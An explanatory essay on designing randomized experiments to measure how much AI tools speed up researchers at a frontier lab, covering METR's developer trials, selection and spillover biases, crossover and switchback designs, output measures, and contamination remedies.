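The main problem in METR's later trial was recruiting developers. More of them than before said they would not do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves. One developer from the first trial, asked to return, told METR he was torn between helping the research and using the tools he liked. People who expect a lot from AI probably gain more from it than average, so a trial without them will tend to underestimate AI's benefit. The pay was also lower than in the first trial, which must have put some people off. Because pay and tools had both changed, the trial data can't show how much each affected recruitment, but METR concluded from interviews and surveys that rising expectations of AI mattered more.

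Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The share of tasks held back is unknown. One developer said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

Developers left other tasks unfinished after random assignment. Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. In the first trial the losses had been nearly even, with seven unfinished tasks without AI and six with it. Uneven losses can badly distort the results. Suppose four tasks would take 2, 2, 2 and 10 hours without AI, an average of 4. If the developer abandons the long one, the recorded average is 2, and working without AI looks twice as fast as it is. Randomization doesn't prevent this, because the assignment affects which tasks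 get finished.

Agents also made time hard to count, since developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. If a developer runs three agents on three tasks and all three are finished after three hours, each task has effectively taken one hour of her time. If each would have taken two hours by hand and she records three hours for each, u comes out as 0.67 when the true figure is 2. She could also overestimate u by counting only the minutes she spent writing prompts.

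Finally, some developers said they wrote more tests or documentation under one condition than the other, or code of a different quality, so a finished task did not always represent the same amount or quality of output.

METR judged that its estimate is probably a lower bound because some people and tasks were missing from the study. It added that these seem to be a minority, which limits the error. The error could be larger at a frontier lab, because the missing developers are the heaviest users of AI and so the most like the lab's own staff.

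### How one missing task changes the estimate

A hypothetical developer has ten tasks. Nine take 5 hours each without AI and 4 with it. The tenth, like the one the METR participant described, takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it.

- With all ten tasks in the draw, the work takes 65 hours without AI and 38 with it, so u is 65/38, or 1.71.
- If she holds back the tenth, the figures are 45 and 36, and u is 1.25.

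The trial misses almost two thirds of the gain, even though the coin is fair and her records are perfect. Collecting more tasks from her would only make the estimate of 1.25 more precise. METR's regression would miss less because it weights long and short tasks equally, but its estimate would still drop from 35% less time to 20% less.

A colleague in the same example has five tasks of each kind, which would take her 125 hours without AI and 30 with it. She declines to take part, so the estimate stays at 1.25, while the true figure for the two of them is 190/68, or about 2.8.

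The error also grows as the tools improve. Suppose a new model cuts three of the first developer's nine ordinary tasks from 4 hours to 1 hour each. Her true u rises from 1.71 to 2.24. But she then doesn't want to do those three without AI either, so she holds them back, and the six tasks she still submits give 1.25 again. This kind of selection can hide the trend completely, which a measure that is always wrong by the same proportion would not do.

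### A reanalysis of the second trial

The blog post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) examined METR's published data for signs that AI helps some tasks and people much more than others. It estimated that AI cut task time by 6% across the whole sample. The cut was 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. In a model that let the effect vary from person to person, the largest estimated individual cut was 25%.

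TFD then made a rough adjustment, assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing half resembled the high end of what the trial observed. The overall cut would then be about 20%, or a u of 1.25, compared with 1.06 in the unadjusted data. TFD chose values that favored a large effect, including the one-hour cutoff. It reported no intervals and did not offer the 20% as a best guess.

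Even so, the true figure could be higher than 20%. TFD could only extrapolate from gains on tasks that people were willing to submit, and even the largest of those gains were modest. Cutting a task from 20 hours to 2 saves 90% of the time, and the published data would not show whether many of the unsubmitted tasks were like that.

### METR's six alternatives

In the same post, METR listed six other ways to study AI's effect on developers. Three of them involve no withholding.

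One alternative is to keep testing AI agents on set tasks, which shows what the agents can do alone but not how much faster a person works with them. Another is to study records of ordinary work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) did this with 300 million work events from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry over to the firms' software output. With agents, code review became the bottleneck because reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. A lab that counted only code would miss this. A lab also couldn't easily use this method on its own staff, because the comparison needs people who have not yet adopted AI.

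A third approach is to ask better questions. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked separately about speed and about value, meaning how much more useful work people produced. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how the first trial had turned out. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

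The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR considered this weak evidence and suggested that a future survey actually take AI away for a month with some probability. That would be randomized withholding, but its purpose would be to make people answer carefully, not to measure what they produce without AI.

The remaining three options are trials. METR could run shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps for higher pay, so that more people comply. It could set the task itself, so that participants can't hold back tasks; METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people worked about 1.8 times as fast with the model Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. Or it could randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. METR expects this design to reduce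 bias from which tasks are included but increase bias from who takes part, since people who dread working without AI will stay away. It would also be less precise, because differences between fast and slow developers would no longer cancel out.

### What an employer could fix

The example lab's rounds are short, like METR's intensive experiments, and they randomize people. Unlike METR, the lab has a complete list of its staff and of the work it has assigned them.

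Drawing names from that list solves the recruitment problem. The researcher who relies most on AI is as likely to be drawn as anyone else, and the lab doesn't have to pay her enough to persuade her to take part. If researchers can refuse, some selection bias returns, though the lab would at least know who refused and how much they had been producing.

The lab could deal with tasks that staff keep out of the experiment by randomly assigning every task in its project tracker to be done with or without AI. But staff would soon learn to finish the tasks suited to AI before anyone entered them in the tracker. Withholding AI from a person for a whole week is harder to get around, because the rule covers all her work, whether or not it is in the tracker.

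A developer who loses AI can still postpone tasks. Suppose the developer with ten tasks works at the lab, and the ten fill a 38-hour week with AI. If she loses AI and works through the same mix, she completes the equivalent of 5.8 tasks, and the lab correctly finds a u of 1.71. If she postpones the 20-hour task until her agents come back and spends the week on ordinary ones, she completes 7.6, and the lab finds 1.32. METR encountered the same bias, but here it arises after the draw. The lab can limit it by recording everyone's plans for the week beforehand and checking which tasks the staff without AI postponed, but it can't force someone to start a 20-hour task that will take two hours with AI the following Monday.

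Comparing whole weeks also keeps abandoned tasks in the data, since they show up as lower output for that week. It removes the need to work out how many hours a task took while three agents were running, because the week is equally long for everyone. The lab would need to check that staff working without AI don't make up the difference in the evenings. It would also need to give credit for partly finished work. Otherwise, someone halfway through a long task on Friday would seem to have done nothing, and u would come out too high.

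Differences in quality would remain. Blind grading could help with those, provided the work itself doesn't reveal who had AI.

A complete list of assigned work may include tasks that people would only do with AI. Some developers in METR's second trial said that they attempted different kinds of task now that they had agents. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data, which would have taken much longer by hand and isn't very important to the project. At a lab where everyone has AI, managers assign work like this because it takes little time. If a researcher without AI builds the dashboard by hand, AI will look extremely valuable, even though she could have skipped the task and lost almost nothing. The lab would have to decide before the draw whether she should build it or skip it.

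## Choosing what to withhold, from whom and for how long

Before its first random draw, the example lab has to decide which tools to withhold, whether to randomize by task, person, team or week, how long each round lasts, and what counts as output. Each decision changes what the resulting u means.

### All AI, agents only, or the newest model

Measuring the full value of u requires withholding all AI tools, including coding agents, chat assistants, code completion, AI summaries in search engines and automatic code reviewers. But the ban needs an exception, because these researchers study AI models. Someone testing whether a new model lies has to run it thousands of times. A workable rule might let her question the model as the subject of her experiment but not use it to write her code or interpret her results.

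A milder option is to withhold autonomous agents but leave chat and code completion. If those two alone would give a u of 1.3 and the full set gives 2, the lab would measure 2/1.3, or about 1.5. Staff would object less and lose less work. But a determined researcher could paste each error message into a chat window, copy back the fix and repeat, which is roughly what an agent does by itself.

The mildest option is to withhold only the newest model, so that an older one serves as the control. METR piloted this in November 2026 in a study where every participant had the same task, speeding up a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training). METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and allowed each participant eight hours of active human time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight,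 a speed-up of about 1.8x.

Nobody had to work without AI, the condition that drove developers away from METR's second trial. The task also had an objective score, but it probably suited AI unusually well, because an agent can change a script, time it and try again without help. A single task can't show how much the speed-up varies between tasks, and METR published the result as an early research note.

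The 1.8 is also a ratio of times, whereas u is a ratio of outputs over the same time. The two are equal only if progress is steady, and optimizing a script usually gets harder as the easy improvements run out. If improvement grew with the square root of hours worked, people with Fable 5 would have achieved only √1.8 (about 1.34) times as much as people without it by the end of the eight hours.

A US export control directive produced a rough version of the same comparison in ordinary work. It cut off access to Fable 5 from June 12 to July 1, 2026, three days after people had started using it. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who lost the model, with 8,908 developers on Opus 4.8 as a control group. The share of the first group's pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5 (interval −1.4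 to +4.3). They did not slow down without it, opening 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after access returned.

This doesn't contradict METR's result. Most of the developers switched to Opus 4.8, a later model than the one in METR's control group, and when Fable 5 returned they named it in only 27% of their pull requests. The merge rate also had little room to rise. Before Fable 5 came out, these developers were already merging 93% of their pull requests within a week, and in a sample that Hua examined, authors had merged 95% of the pull requests themselves. A better model might have let them do larger or harder work in each pull request, which neither the merge rate nor the number of pull requests would reveal. A lab that withholds only the newest model is looking for a smaller effect than one that withholds everything, so it needs a more sensitive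 measure than these.

### Multiplying a chain of comparisons

Comparisons between successive models can add up to a long-run figure. Suppose the example lab withholds all AI once and finds u₀. After each later release it measures r, the output with the new model divided by the output with the one before. After k releases,

u = u₀ × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

With u₀ = 1.5 and ratios of 1.2, 1.3 and 1.1, the current u is about 2.6. Without u₀, the ratios give only the gain since the first model in the chain, a factor of 1.7.

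Multiplying the estimates also compounds their errors. The logarithms of the estimates add, and so do the variances of those logarithms if the errors are independent. Suppose the lab has four estimates of 1.4, each with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 1.8. Their product is 3.8, with an interval from about 2.3 to 6.3. The ends of each single interval are a factor of about 1.28 from the estimate, and for the product that factor is 1.28 to the power √4, or 1.64.

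Biases accumulate faster than random errors. If the lab always tests new models on tasks that suit them, and each estimate is 10% too high, the product of four estimates is 46% too high.

If every model were tested on the same tasks, changes in the choice of tasks would not affect the chain of comparisons between models. The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes timing engineers on a fixed set of tasks with each new model and comparing the results with estimates of how long the tasks would have taken without AI. Its example is writing a simple JavaScript interpreter, which it estimates would have taken 80 hours without AI in 2022. Fifty tasks averaging an hour each with AI would cost about $10,000 per model, and perhaps ten times that with experts in a field such as AI research. A constant error in the estimates of unassisted time would not distort the trend,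 but the tasks would gradually become less like the lab's current work.

The example lab could combine the approaches by withholding only the newest model in ten of its twelve rounds and all AI in the other two. Each round without any AI would give a new u₀, so errors could build up for only six months. This schedule would also cut the time people spend entirely without AI from 360 person-weeks a year to 60. But the lab would observe u directly only twice a year, with 30 people each time.

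### Tasks, people, teams or the whole lab

Randomizing tasks, as METR did in its developer trials, measures how much time AI saves on a typical task when the person has AI for the rest of her work. Each person supplies many comparisons, so Becker and colleagues could get 246 tasks from 16 developers. Apart from the tasks that people hold back, the weakness is that one person's tasks can affect each other. A researcher can have agents working on one task while she does another by hand, and what she learns from AI on one task may help her with the next. This design also can't detect whether AI changes which tasks she takes on.

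Randomizing people for a week covers everything they do that week, including which tasks they choose. It shows what one person loses when she goes without AI and her colleagues don't. But researchers differ a great deal from one another, and those differences can make the effect of AI hard to detect.

A crossover design removes much of that variation by measuring each person both with and without AI, in random order, and comparing the two results. In the lopsided draw, 18 of the 30 withheld staff were fast researchers, and the lab estimated u at 1.4. Those 30 people averaged 6.4 units without AI and average 9.6 in an ordinary week with it, so comparing them with themselves gives 9.6/6.4 = 1.5, the correct value of u.

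The lab still needs the comparison staff because conditions change from week to week. If a new cluster of chips raises everyone's output by 10% in the withheld week, the 30 produce 7.0 units and their ratio falls to 1.36. The comparison staff's output also rises by 10%, so the lab multiplies the ratio by 1.1 and gets 1.5 again.

The example lab's program is only partly a crossover because, with a 5% chance of losing AI for a week in each of the year's twelve rounds, about 324 of the 600 researchers would never lose it, 205 would lose it once and 71 more than once. Withholding AI from everyone for exactly one week would take 600 person-weeks a year instead of 360. A crossover also fails if the effects of one condition last into the other. A researcher who returns with a backlog of work for her agents may have an unusually productive week, so the lab should compare her withheld week with weeks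 further away.

Drawing three whole teams instead of 30 individuals would keep close colleagues under the same condition, which limits spillovers between them. It would also show how a team divides its work when no member has AI. But the lab would have only three independent units per round, and one failed training run can ruin a week for all ten people on a team. Teams can serve as their own controls too, which helps, but it takes 20 rounds to draw all 60 once.

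The lab could also switch AI off for everyone in randomly chosen weeks. Statisticians call this a switchback experiment, and online companies do something similar. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company testing a new pricing algorithm. If only some drivers get the new prices, their behavior affects the drivers who still have the old ones, so comparing the two groups gives a biased answer. The company therefore randomly chooses, for each period, whether the whole city gets the old or the new prices.

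The complication is carryover, meaning that one period's condition affects output in later periods. Bojinov and colleagues assume that it lasts for at most m periods and define the effect as

τ = average over t of [Yₜ(1, …, 1) − Yₜ(0, …, 0)]

Here Yₜ is the output in period t, and each bracket lists the conditions in that period and the m periods before it. The formula compares output after an unbroken stretch with the treatment to output after an unbroken stretch without it. If losing AI still affects work one week later, a week counts only when the week before it had the same condition. With a fair coin toss every week, that rules out about half the weeks.

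Bojinov and colleagues warn that switchback estimates have large variances, because precision depends on how many times the condition is assigned. A ride-hailing company that switches hourly has 336 periods in two weeks, while a lab that switches weekly has 52 in a year. Switching off AI across the example lab for one week would use 600 person-weeks, more than the program's whole annual budget, and ten such weeks would take up 19% of the year's research time. This design would capture every interaction between colleagues, but no lab is likely to agree to it.

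A less disruptive version switches many units separately. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) analyzes designs in which each unit gets an independent, possibly biased coin toss at each switching point. The example lab's monthly draw, which gives each researcher a 5% chance of selection, differs only in fixing the total at 30. Separate tosses would select anywhere from about 20 to 40.

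### How long a round should last

A research result can take months, but few labs would leave someone without AI for that long. The example lab's 360 person-weeks could be split into 1,800 single days, 360 weeks, 90 four-week periods or about 28 three-month periods. Single days give the most comparisons, but anyone can fill one day with reading and meetings. In four weeks, people can finish an experiment and adjust to working without AI. After three months the lab could see whether projects succeeded, but with only 28 people a year, the result would depend mostly on luck in their projects.

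Frequent model releases are another reason to keep rounds short. Luca Righetti's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* (METR, 2026) describes a trial he ran with the research group Active Site in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet while practicing basic laboratory biology for eight weeks. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, which is too short for such a trial.

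Righetti proposes running thorough trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies can run on every model. He adds that this is safe only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards when a later trial shows the need. He also suggests a "continuous" trial, which would keep recruiting new participants as new models come out. A standing program is a continuous trial that uses a lab's own staff as participants.

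Righetti's account of the costs also supports a standing program. The biology trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Most of the cost was fixed, so adding another model would have been fairly simple, and he considers skilled organizers scarcer than money. A lab that runs rounds every month can keep its organizers and spread the cost of designing the program over many rounds.

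Anthropic alone was releasing models quickly in 2026. Hua counts eight upgrades to its Opus and Sonnet models between February and September, about one a month. A three-month round would blend the effects of several models, while most one-week rounds would fall between releases. The lab should still record which model each person used on each day. If it is withholding only the newest model, it should also let the comparison staff get used to that model first. In Righetti's trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, though photos might have helped them troubleshoot experiments. Frontier researchers are far more skilled users, but even they don't get the most out of a new model on its first day. (Anthropic's planned 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research would leave time to prepare such a round.)

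One week is a sensible standard length, but the lab should occasionally run a longer round as a check. It could withhold AI from 15 people for four weeks, which takes as many person-weeks as two ordinary rounds, and see whether the gap between them and their colleagues grows or shrinks.

### Whether staff should know their dates

Staff should know when the rounds are, but they should not know far in advance that they will be in one. Switchback analysis normally assumes that output in one period doesn't depend on later conditions. Bojinov and colleagues note that this holds for a ride-hailing company, because passengers don't know the next hour's price. But a researcher who knows that she will lose AI next week can have her agents write next week's code today, so the warning would change her output in both weeks.

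With a 5% chance of losing AI, few people would rearrange their work just in case. The lab could therefore publish a calendar of rounds but tell the 30 people only on the Monday morning. Some of them will be facing a deadline, so before each draw the lab could let people declare a limited number of weeks in which they can't take part, and leave them out of both groups in those weeks. The comparison would remain fair, but it would miss some of the busiest weeks, when AI may be most valuable.

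A rota would share the burden more evenly, but people could predict when they would lose AI. Suppose that nobody can lose it a second time until everyone has had a turn. With 30 people per round, a full cycle takes 20 rounds. By the sixteenth round, each person still waiting has a 20% chance of being picked next, and before the twentieth, the last 30 know they will be picked. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* excludes fixed and cyclical schedules because each assignment has to involve some chance. A better compromise is to excuse people for the three rounds after their own and leave them out of the comparison in those rounds. That leaves about 510 people in each draw and raises their chance of losing AI only from 5% to 5.9%.

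### What to record

Researchers who dislike the program can make working without AI look hopeless, and managers may prefer a low u if a high one would trigger stricter safety rules. The lab needs a measure that neither group can easily skew.

Hours per task is a good measure when everyone does the same task and the result has a clear score. In ordinary work, people can pad their hours or finish a task to a lower standard. METR also found that time records became unreliable when developers ran several agents at once.

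To take account of quality, each researcher could submit the week's code, results and notes at the end of a round, and reviewers from other teams could grade the work without knowing who had AI. Grading can reveal shortcomings that standard tests miss. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI judged six models on tasks from its own work by the standard it expects of employees. None of the models met that standard, not even the two that top the Epoch Capabilities Index.

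Reviewers may still recognize AI's writing style or give higher marks to longer reports. Grades like those in the Procter & Gamble experiment also don't convert directly into u. The lab could instead ask reviewers how many days of unassisted work each submission represents, though they would be guessing. It should not use its own models as graders, because they would be grading work they helped produce.

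Counting completed experiments takes less work, because the computing cluster already logs them. But the count can overstate AI's benefit, because researchers can split one experiment into five, and with AI they may run experiments they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the effort. The count can also understate the benefit when compute is limited. If a team has enough chips for ten runs a week and would use them all with or without AI, the count gives a u of 1, even if people with AI choose much better experiments.

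Automated tests don't solve the quality problem either. According to METR's research notes, maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests.

Counts of code are a poor substitute for research output because coding is only part of the job. *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, a note by Thomas Kwa of METR (2026), gives a formula for converting a coding speed-up into a researcher's overall uplift:

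u = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

β is the share of time the researcher spent coding before AI, g is how much faster she now codes per hour, and σ measures how easily extra code can substitute for her other work. The formula assumes that she divides her time in the best way both before and after getting AI. If she spent half her time coding and now codes four times as fast, the results are as follows.

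| How easily code substitutes for other work | Increase in code written | u |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 2.7 times | 1.8 |
| Moderately (σ → 1) | 4 times | 2.0 |
| Easily (σ = 2) | 6.4 times | 2.5 |

The increase in code overstates u by a different amount in every row. Kwa applied the model to Anthropic's eightfold increase in code and argued that coding agents alone plausibly make the company's individual researchers more than twice as productive. That conclusion depends on the model's assumptions, while a withholding round would compare the researchers' output directly.

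Milestones, such as a finished paper or a training method that the lab adopts, are closest to what the lab cares about, but they are rare. If a researcher reaches one every six months, the program's 360 withheld person-weeks a year would include about 14. A researcher could also hold back an announcement until the round is over. Smaller steps are more frequent but may not lead to a result. In Righetti's trial, AI showed signs of helping with individual steps but had no significant effect on whether people completed the three core tasks.

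The lab also has to decide which tasks to count and how to value them. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), another note from METR, distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on 20 analyses. With AI, she finishes them in 20 hours and spends the other 20 making 20 dashboards that would each take 20 hours without AI. On her old tasks, u is 2. Her new mix of work would take 440 hours without AI, so u is 11 on that mix. If a dashboard is worth a quarter as much as an analysis, the value of her week has risen from the equivalent of 20 analyses to 25, so u is 1.25 when measured by value.

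The right measure of whether AI speeds up research is the value of the research produced. This favors blind grading by people who know the field, with counts of experiments and milestones as checks. Staff should also record their predictions before the first round, since Righetti found that forecasts made before the biology trial gave a useful comparison for its results.

The table compares the main designs, including several that nobody is known to have tried at a frontier lab.

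| Design | What it measures | Main weakness | Where it has been used |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI withheld from random tasks | Time AI saves on the tasks people submit | People hold back tasks they want AI for | METR's two developer trials |
| Older model as control on a set task | Gain from one model to another | Covers one kind of work and has no baseline without AI | METR's November 2026 pilot |
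| Newest model withheld in ordinary work | Gain from the latest release | Small effects, and errors that build up along a chain | The Fable 5 suspension studied by Hua, which was not randomized |
| Agents withheld, chat kept | What agents add to other AI | People can imitate an agent through chat | No known trial |
| All AI withheld from random people for a week | u for one person whose colleagues keep AI | Help from colleagues and postponed work | No known trial at a frontier lab |
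| All AI withheld from random teams for a week | u for a team working without AI | Only three independent units per round | No known trial at a frontier lab |
| AI switched on and off for the whole lab | u for the lab as a whole | 600 person-weeks for each week without AI | Pricing tests at ride-hailing companies, but no known trial at a lab |

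## How colleagues' AI use contaminates the comparison

When the example lab withholds AI from 30 researchers, the other 570 keep theirs. The 30 still run their colleagues' code, train models on their data and read their messages, and much of that work comes from AI. Some of the 30 may also break the rule and use AI themselves. The lab wants to know how research would go if nobody there had AI, but it only observes 30 people working without it among colleagues who still use it. The resulting estimate of u is usually too low, though it can also be too high.

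### How little of a lab is free of AI

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own workforce, reports that by August 2026 its AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for the research organization. The study counted sessions that employees started themselves, including any helper agents those sessions launched. It left out waits longer than 30 minutes and assumed everyone worked a 40-hour week. The true ratio is higher because the count excludes agents that run entirely on their own, as 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* points out.

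An agent hour is not equivalent to a human hour. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions went on waiting for human input. But the ratio of agent hours to human hours still shows how little a small round would change. If the example lab had 19 agent hours per human hour, its agents would work 456,000 hours a week alongside its researchers' 24,000. Withholding AI from 30 people for a week would remove 5% of the agent hours, and those people would still be in a lab where agents worked about 18 hours for every human hour.

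Agents also take part in ordinary office communication, and Wilmers and colleagues describe them joining Slack chats and scheduling meetings. *Anthropic's @Claude Enters Workplace As A Slack Channel Coworker* (Montti, 2026) describes a version of Claude, offered since June 2026, that works inside shared Slack channels and remembers the conversations there. Even nontechnical employees at Anthropic have personal agents that monitor their email and calendars and brief them before meetings. A researcher without AI tools could avoid all this by talking to colleagues privately, but according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the workforce study called unlogged meetings and direct messages "invisible, confusing, and discouraged". The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026) describes growing pressure on staff at other companies, too, to communicate in ways that let AI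 collect the information.

### One person's uplift and the whole lab's

A simple model separates the effect of a researcher's own AI from the effect of her colleagues' AI:

log output = a + b·A + g·S

A is 1 if she has AI and 0 if she doesn't, and S is the share of her colleagues who have it. Her log output in a lab with no AI is a, the effect of her own AI is b, and the spillover g is the effect of all her colleagues having AI rather than none. The model uses logarithms because AI is more likely to multiply output than to add a fixed amount.

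In an ordinary round, about 95% of each researcher's colleagues have AI. The comparison staff's log output is a + b + 0.95g and the withheld staff's is a + 0.95g. The difference is b, because the spillover term, 0.95g, cancels out, however many rounds are run. But the effect of AI on the whole lab is b + g, the difference between a lab where everyone has it and one where nobody does.

If b = 0.5 and g = 0.2, the trial finds a u of e^0.5, or 1.65, while the full effect is e^0.7, or 2.01. If g were −0.2 because colleagues' AI use hindered researchers, the trial would still find 1.65, but the full effect would be e^0.3, or 1.35.

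The 1.65 uplift is what one researcher gains from AI when her colleagues already have it, which would help a manager decide whether to buy her more AI. Anthropic's policy threshold, however, concerns how fast the whole company makes progress. A lab where AI had doubled output could run the program flawlessly, measure 1.65, and wrongly conclude that it was well short of doubling.

The gap doesn't depend on the model being exactly right. Write Y(own AI, share of colleagues with AI) for average output. Then

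Y(1,1)/Y(0,0) = [Y(1,1)/Y(0,1)] × [Y(0,1)/Y(0,0)]

The left side is the full effect. An ordinary round closely approximates the first bracket. The second bracket is the effect of colleagues' AI use on people without AI themselves, and the lab can't measure it without observing people whose colleagues have also lost AI.

Studies without randomization have the same gap. In Anthropic's workforce study, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, they controlled for fixed differences between people and for monthly changes that affected everyone. The adopters began adding much more code. But if colleagues' agents were raising everyone's output, the monthly adjustment would have removed that shared gain. The result is therefore closer to b than to b + g. Wilmers and colleagues also caution that engineers did not adopt the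 tools at random.

### Which way each route biases the result

A researcher assigned to work without AI who secretly uses a chatbot on her phone produces more than she would without it. This narrows the gap between the groups, so the estimate of u is too low both for one person and for the whole lab.

A withheld researcher can also have a colleague run queries for her, for example by describing a bug to a teammate whose agent fixes it. Her output rises and the teammate loses a little time, both of which lower the estimate of u. The teammate's lost time has the smaller effect. Even if each withheld researcher took 2% of the week from all nine of her teammates, the average output of the comparison staff would fall by only about 1%.

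**Code, data and reviews made with AI.** The rules allow a researcher whose AI tools are withheld to call a function that an agent wrote last month, train a model on data that AI cleaned, or read a review that a colleague drafted with Claude. She would have this help whenever she alone lost AI, so it doesn't bias the estimate of b, but it does make the result too low as an estimate for the whole lab. The inherited code is probably useful. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Wilmers and colleagues) compares agent-written and human-written code from the same person, in the same month and directory, and reports no difference in how often engineers later deleted or reverted the two kinds.

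The volume of AI output can have the opposite effect. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) cites the study's calculation that an engineering or research employee would need 424 hours to read one week of agent output at 250 words a minute, which is more than six million words. Nobody reads it all, but people with AI can have an agent check a colleague's changes, while a researcher without AI has to read them herself. If this makes her slower than she would be in a lab where people wrote everything by hand, the round overstates the full effect.

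**Agents in shared channels.** If a researcher whose AI tools are withheld posts a question in a channel and an agent answers it, she is using AI, and u comes out too low. A rule could forbid her to call on the agent, but it could hardly stop her from reading its answers to other people. If she leaves the channel to avoid those answers, she also misses what her human colleagues write there. This lowers her output for a reason that would not exist in a lab without AI, which makes u too high.

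**Competition for compute.** Comparison staff can use compute that withheld staff would otherwise have used. Suppose the example lab's cluster can run 1,200 experiments a week, and each researcher submits two a week without AI and four with it. Without AI, the lab's 600 researchers would submit 1,200, and the cluster would run them all. During a round, the 570 researchers with AI submit four each and the 30 without it submit two each, for a total of 2,340. If the cluster runs a random 1,200 of these, each comparison researcher gets about 2.05 experiments on average and each withheld researcher about 1.03. The lab would estimate u at 2, although its cluster runs 1,200 experiments a week with or without AI. In the model, b is 0.69 and g is −0.69, so they cancel.

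A fixed allocation of two experiments per person would correct this, because both groups would run two. The lab could reserve each withheld researcher's share of the cluster for the week without changing how everyone else competes for the rest.

### When withheld staff keep part of the benefit

The take-up correction treats AI use as all or nothing, but many withheld researchers would get a little help. If they keep a fraction k of AI's benefit, measured in logs, the lab observes

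observed u = u^(1 − k)

If withheld staff keep 40% of the benefit of their own AI (k = 0.4), a true doubling would appear in the trial as a factor of 2^0.6, or 1.52. Spillovers widen the gap. In the lab with b = 0.5 and g = 0.2, the same k would lower the trial's result from 1.65 to 1.35, when the full effect is 2.01.

The lab can reverse the formula to find the true u only if it knows k. An observed value of 1.52 corresponds to a true u of 1.7 if k is 0.2, and to 2.8 if k is 0.6.

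The more serious problem is that k probably rises as the tools improve, because people have more to gain from breaking the rule. Suppose that over a year the true u rises from 2 to 4 while k rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The lab would measure 2^0.8 in the first round and 4^0.4 in the last. Both equal 1.74, so the lab would see no change even though AI's effect had doubled.

### Blocks, logs and amnesty

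People who run trials of how AI affects human performance already worry about rule-breaking. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 of these practitioners in July and August 2025. The trials had a median of 110 participants and covered biology, software, cybersecurity, medicine and other fields. Paskov and colleagues use "contamination" only for control participants who get hold of AI directly, and "spillover" for benefits that spread through conversation, shared strategies or joint work. They judge that both problems also affected earlier kinds of trial, but that the standard remedies are inadequate for AI.

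One practitioner expected much more cheating than in a drug trial, where a patient in the control group probably couldn't obtain the drug. The interviews also pointed to a conflict between realism and control. Long trials in real workplaces resemble actual AI use, but they give people more time and more ways to share AI's benefits. Short trials under close supervision avoid this but may not reflect how people work. The risk of sharing is relatively high in a week of ordinary research among close colleagues.

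The practitioners suggested several remedies:

- blocking AI sites on the network, or lending people restricted laptops
- monitoring AI use in the control group and removing people who break the rule
- offering an amnesty after the trial, so that people can admit violations without penalty and the researchers can exclude their data
- keeping the two groups apart through staggered schedules or by recruiting people who don't know each other
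- giving people reasons to comply, so that the trial doesn't rely on catching them

These suggestions come from experience, and Paskov and colleagues did not measure how well any of them works. Only one of the 16 people worked at an AI company.

A frontier lab can apply some of these remedies more easily than an outside researcher can, because it runs its own models and can suspend 30 people's access in minutes. It would have to preserve their access to the models they study. The lab can't block a rival's chatbot on a personal phone, and suspending access doesn't remove AI-written code from the shared repository.

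Logs of AI use would show whether withheld staff had used their work accounts, though monitoring raises privacy concerns. A query that a teammate runs as a favor looks like any other query in the logs, but because the draw is random, the lab can estimate how common such favors are by comparing teams. Before the round, teams with a withheld member should have used AI about as much as other teams, apart from chance. If the teammates of withheld staff use noticeably more AI during the round than people on other teams, some of the extra use is probably on the withheld person's behalf. Teammates may also be using AI for work they have taken over from that person, so the excess is a warning sign rather than a precise measure of k.

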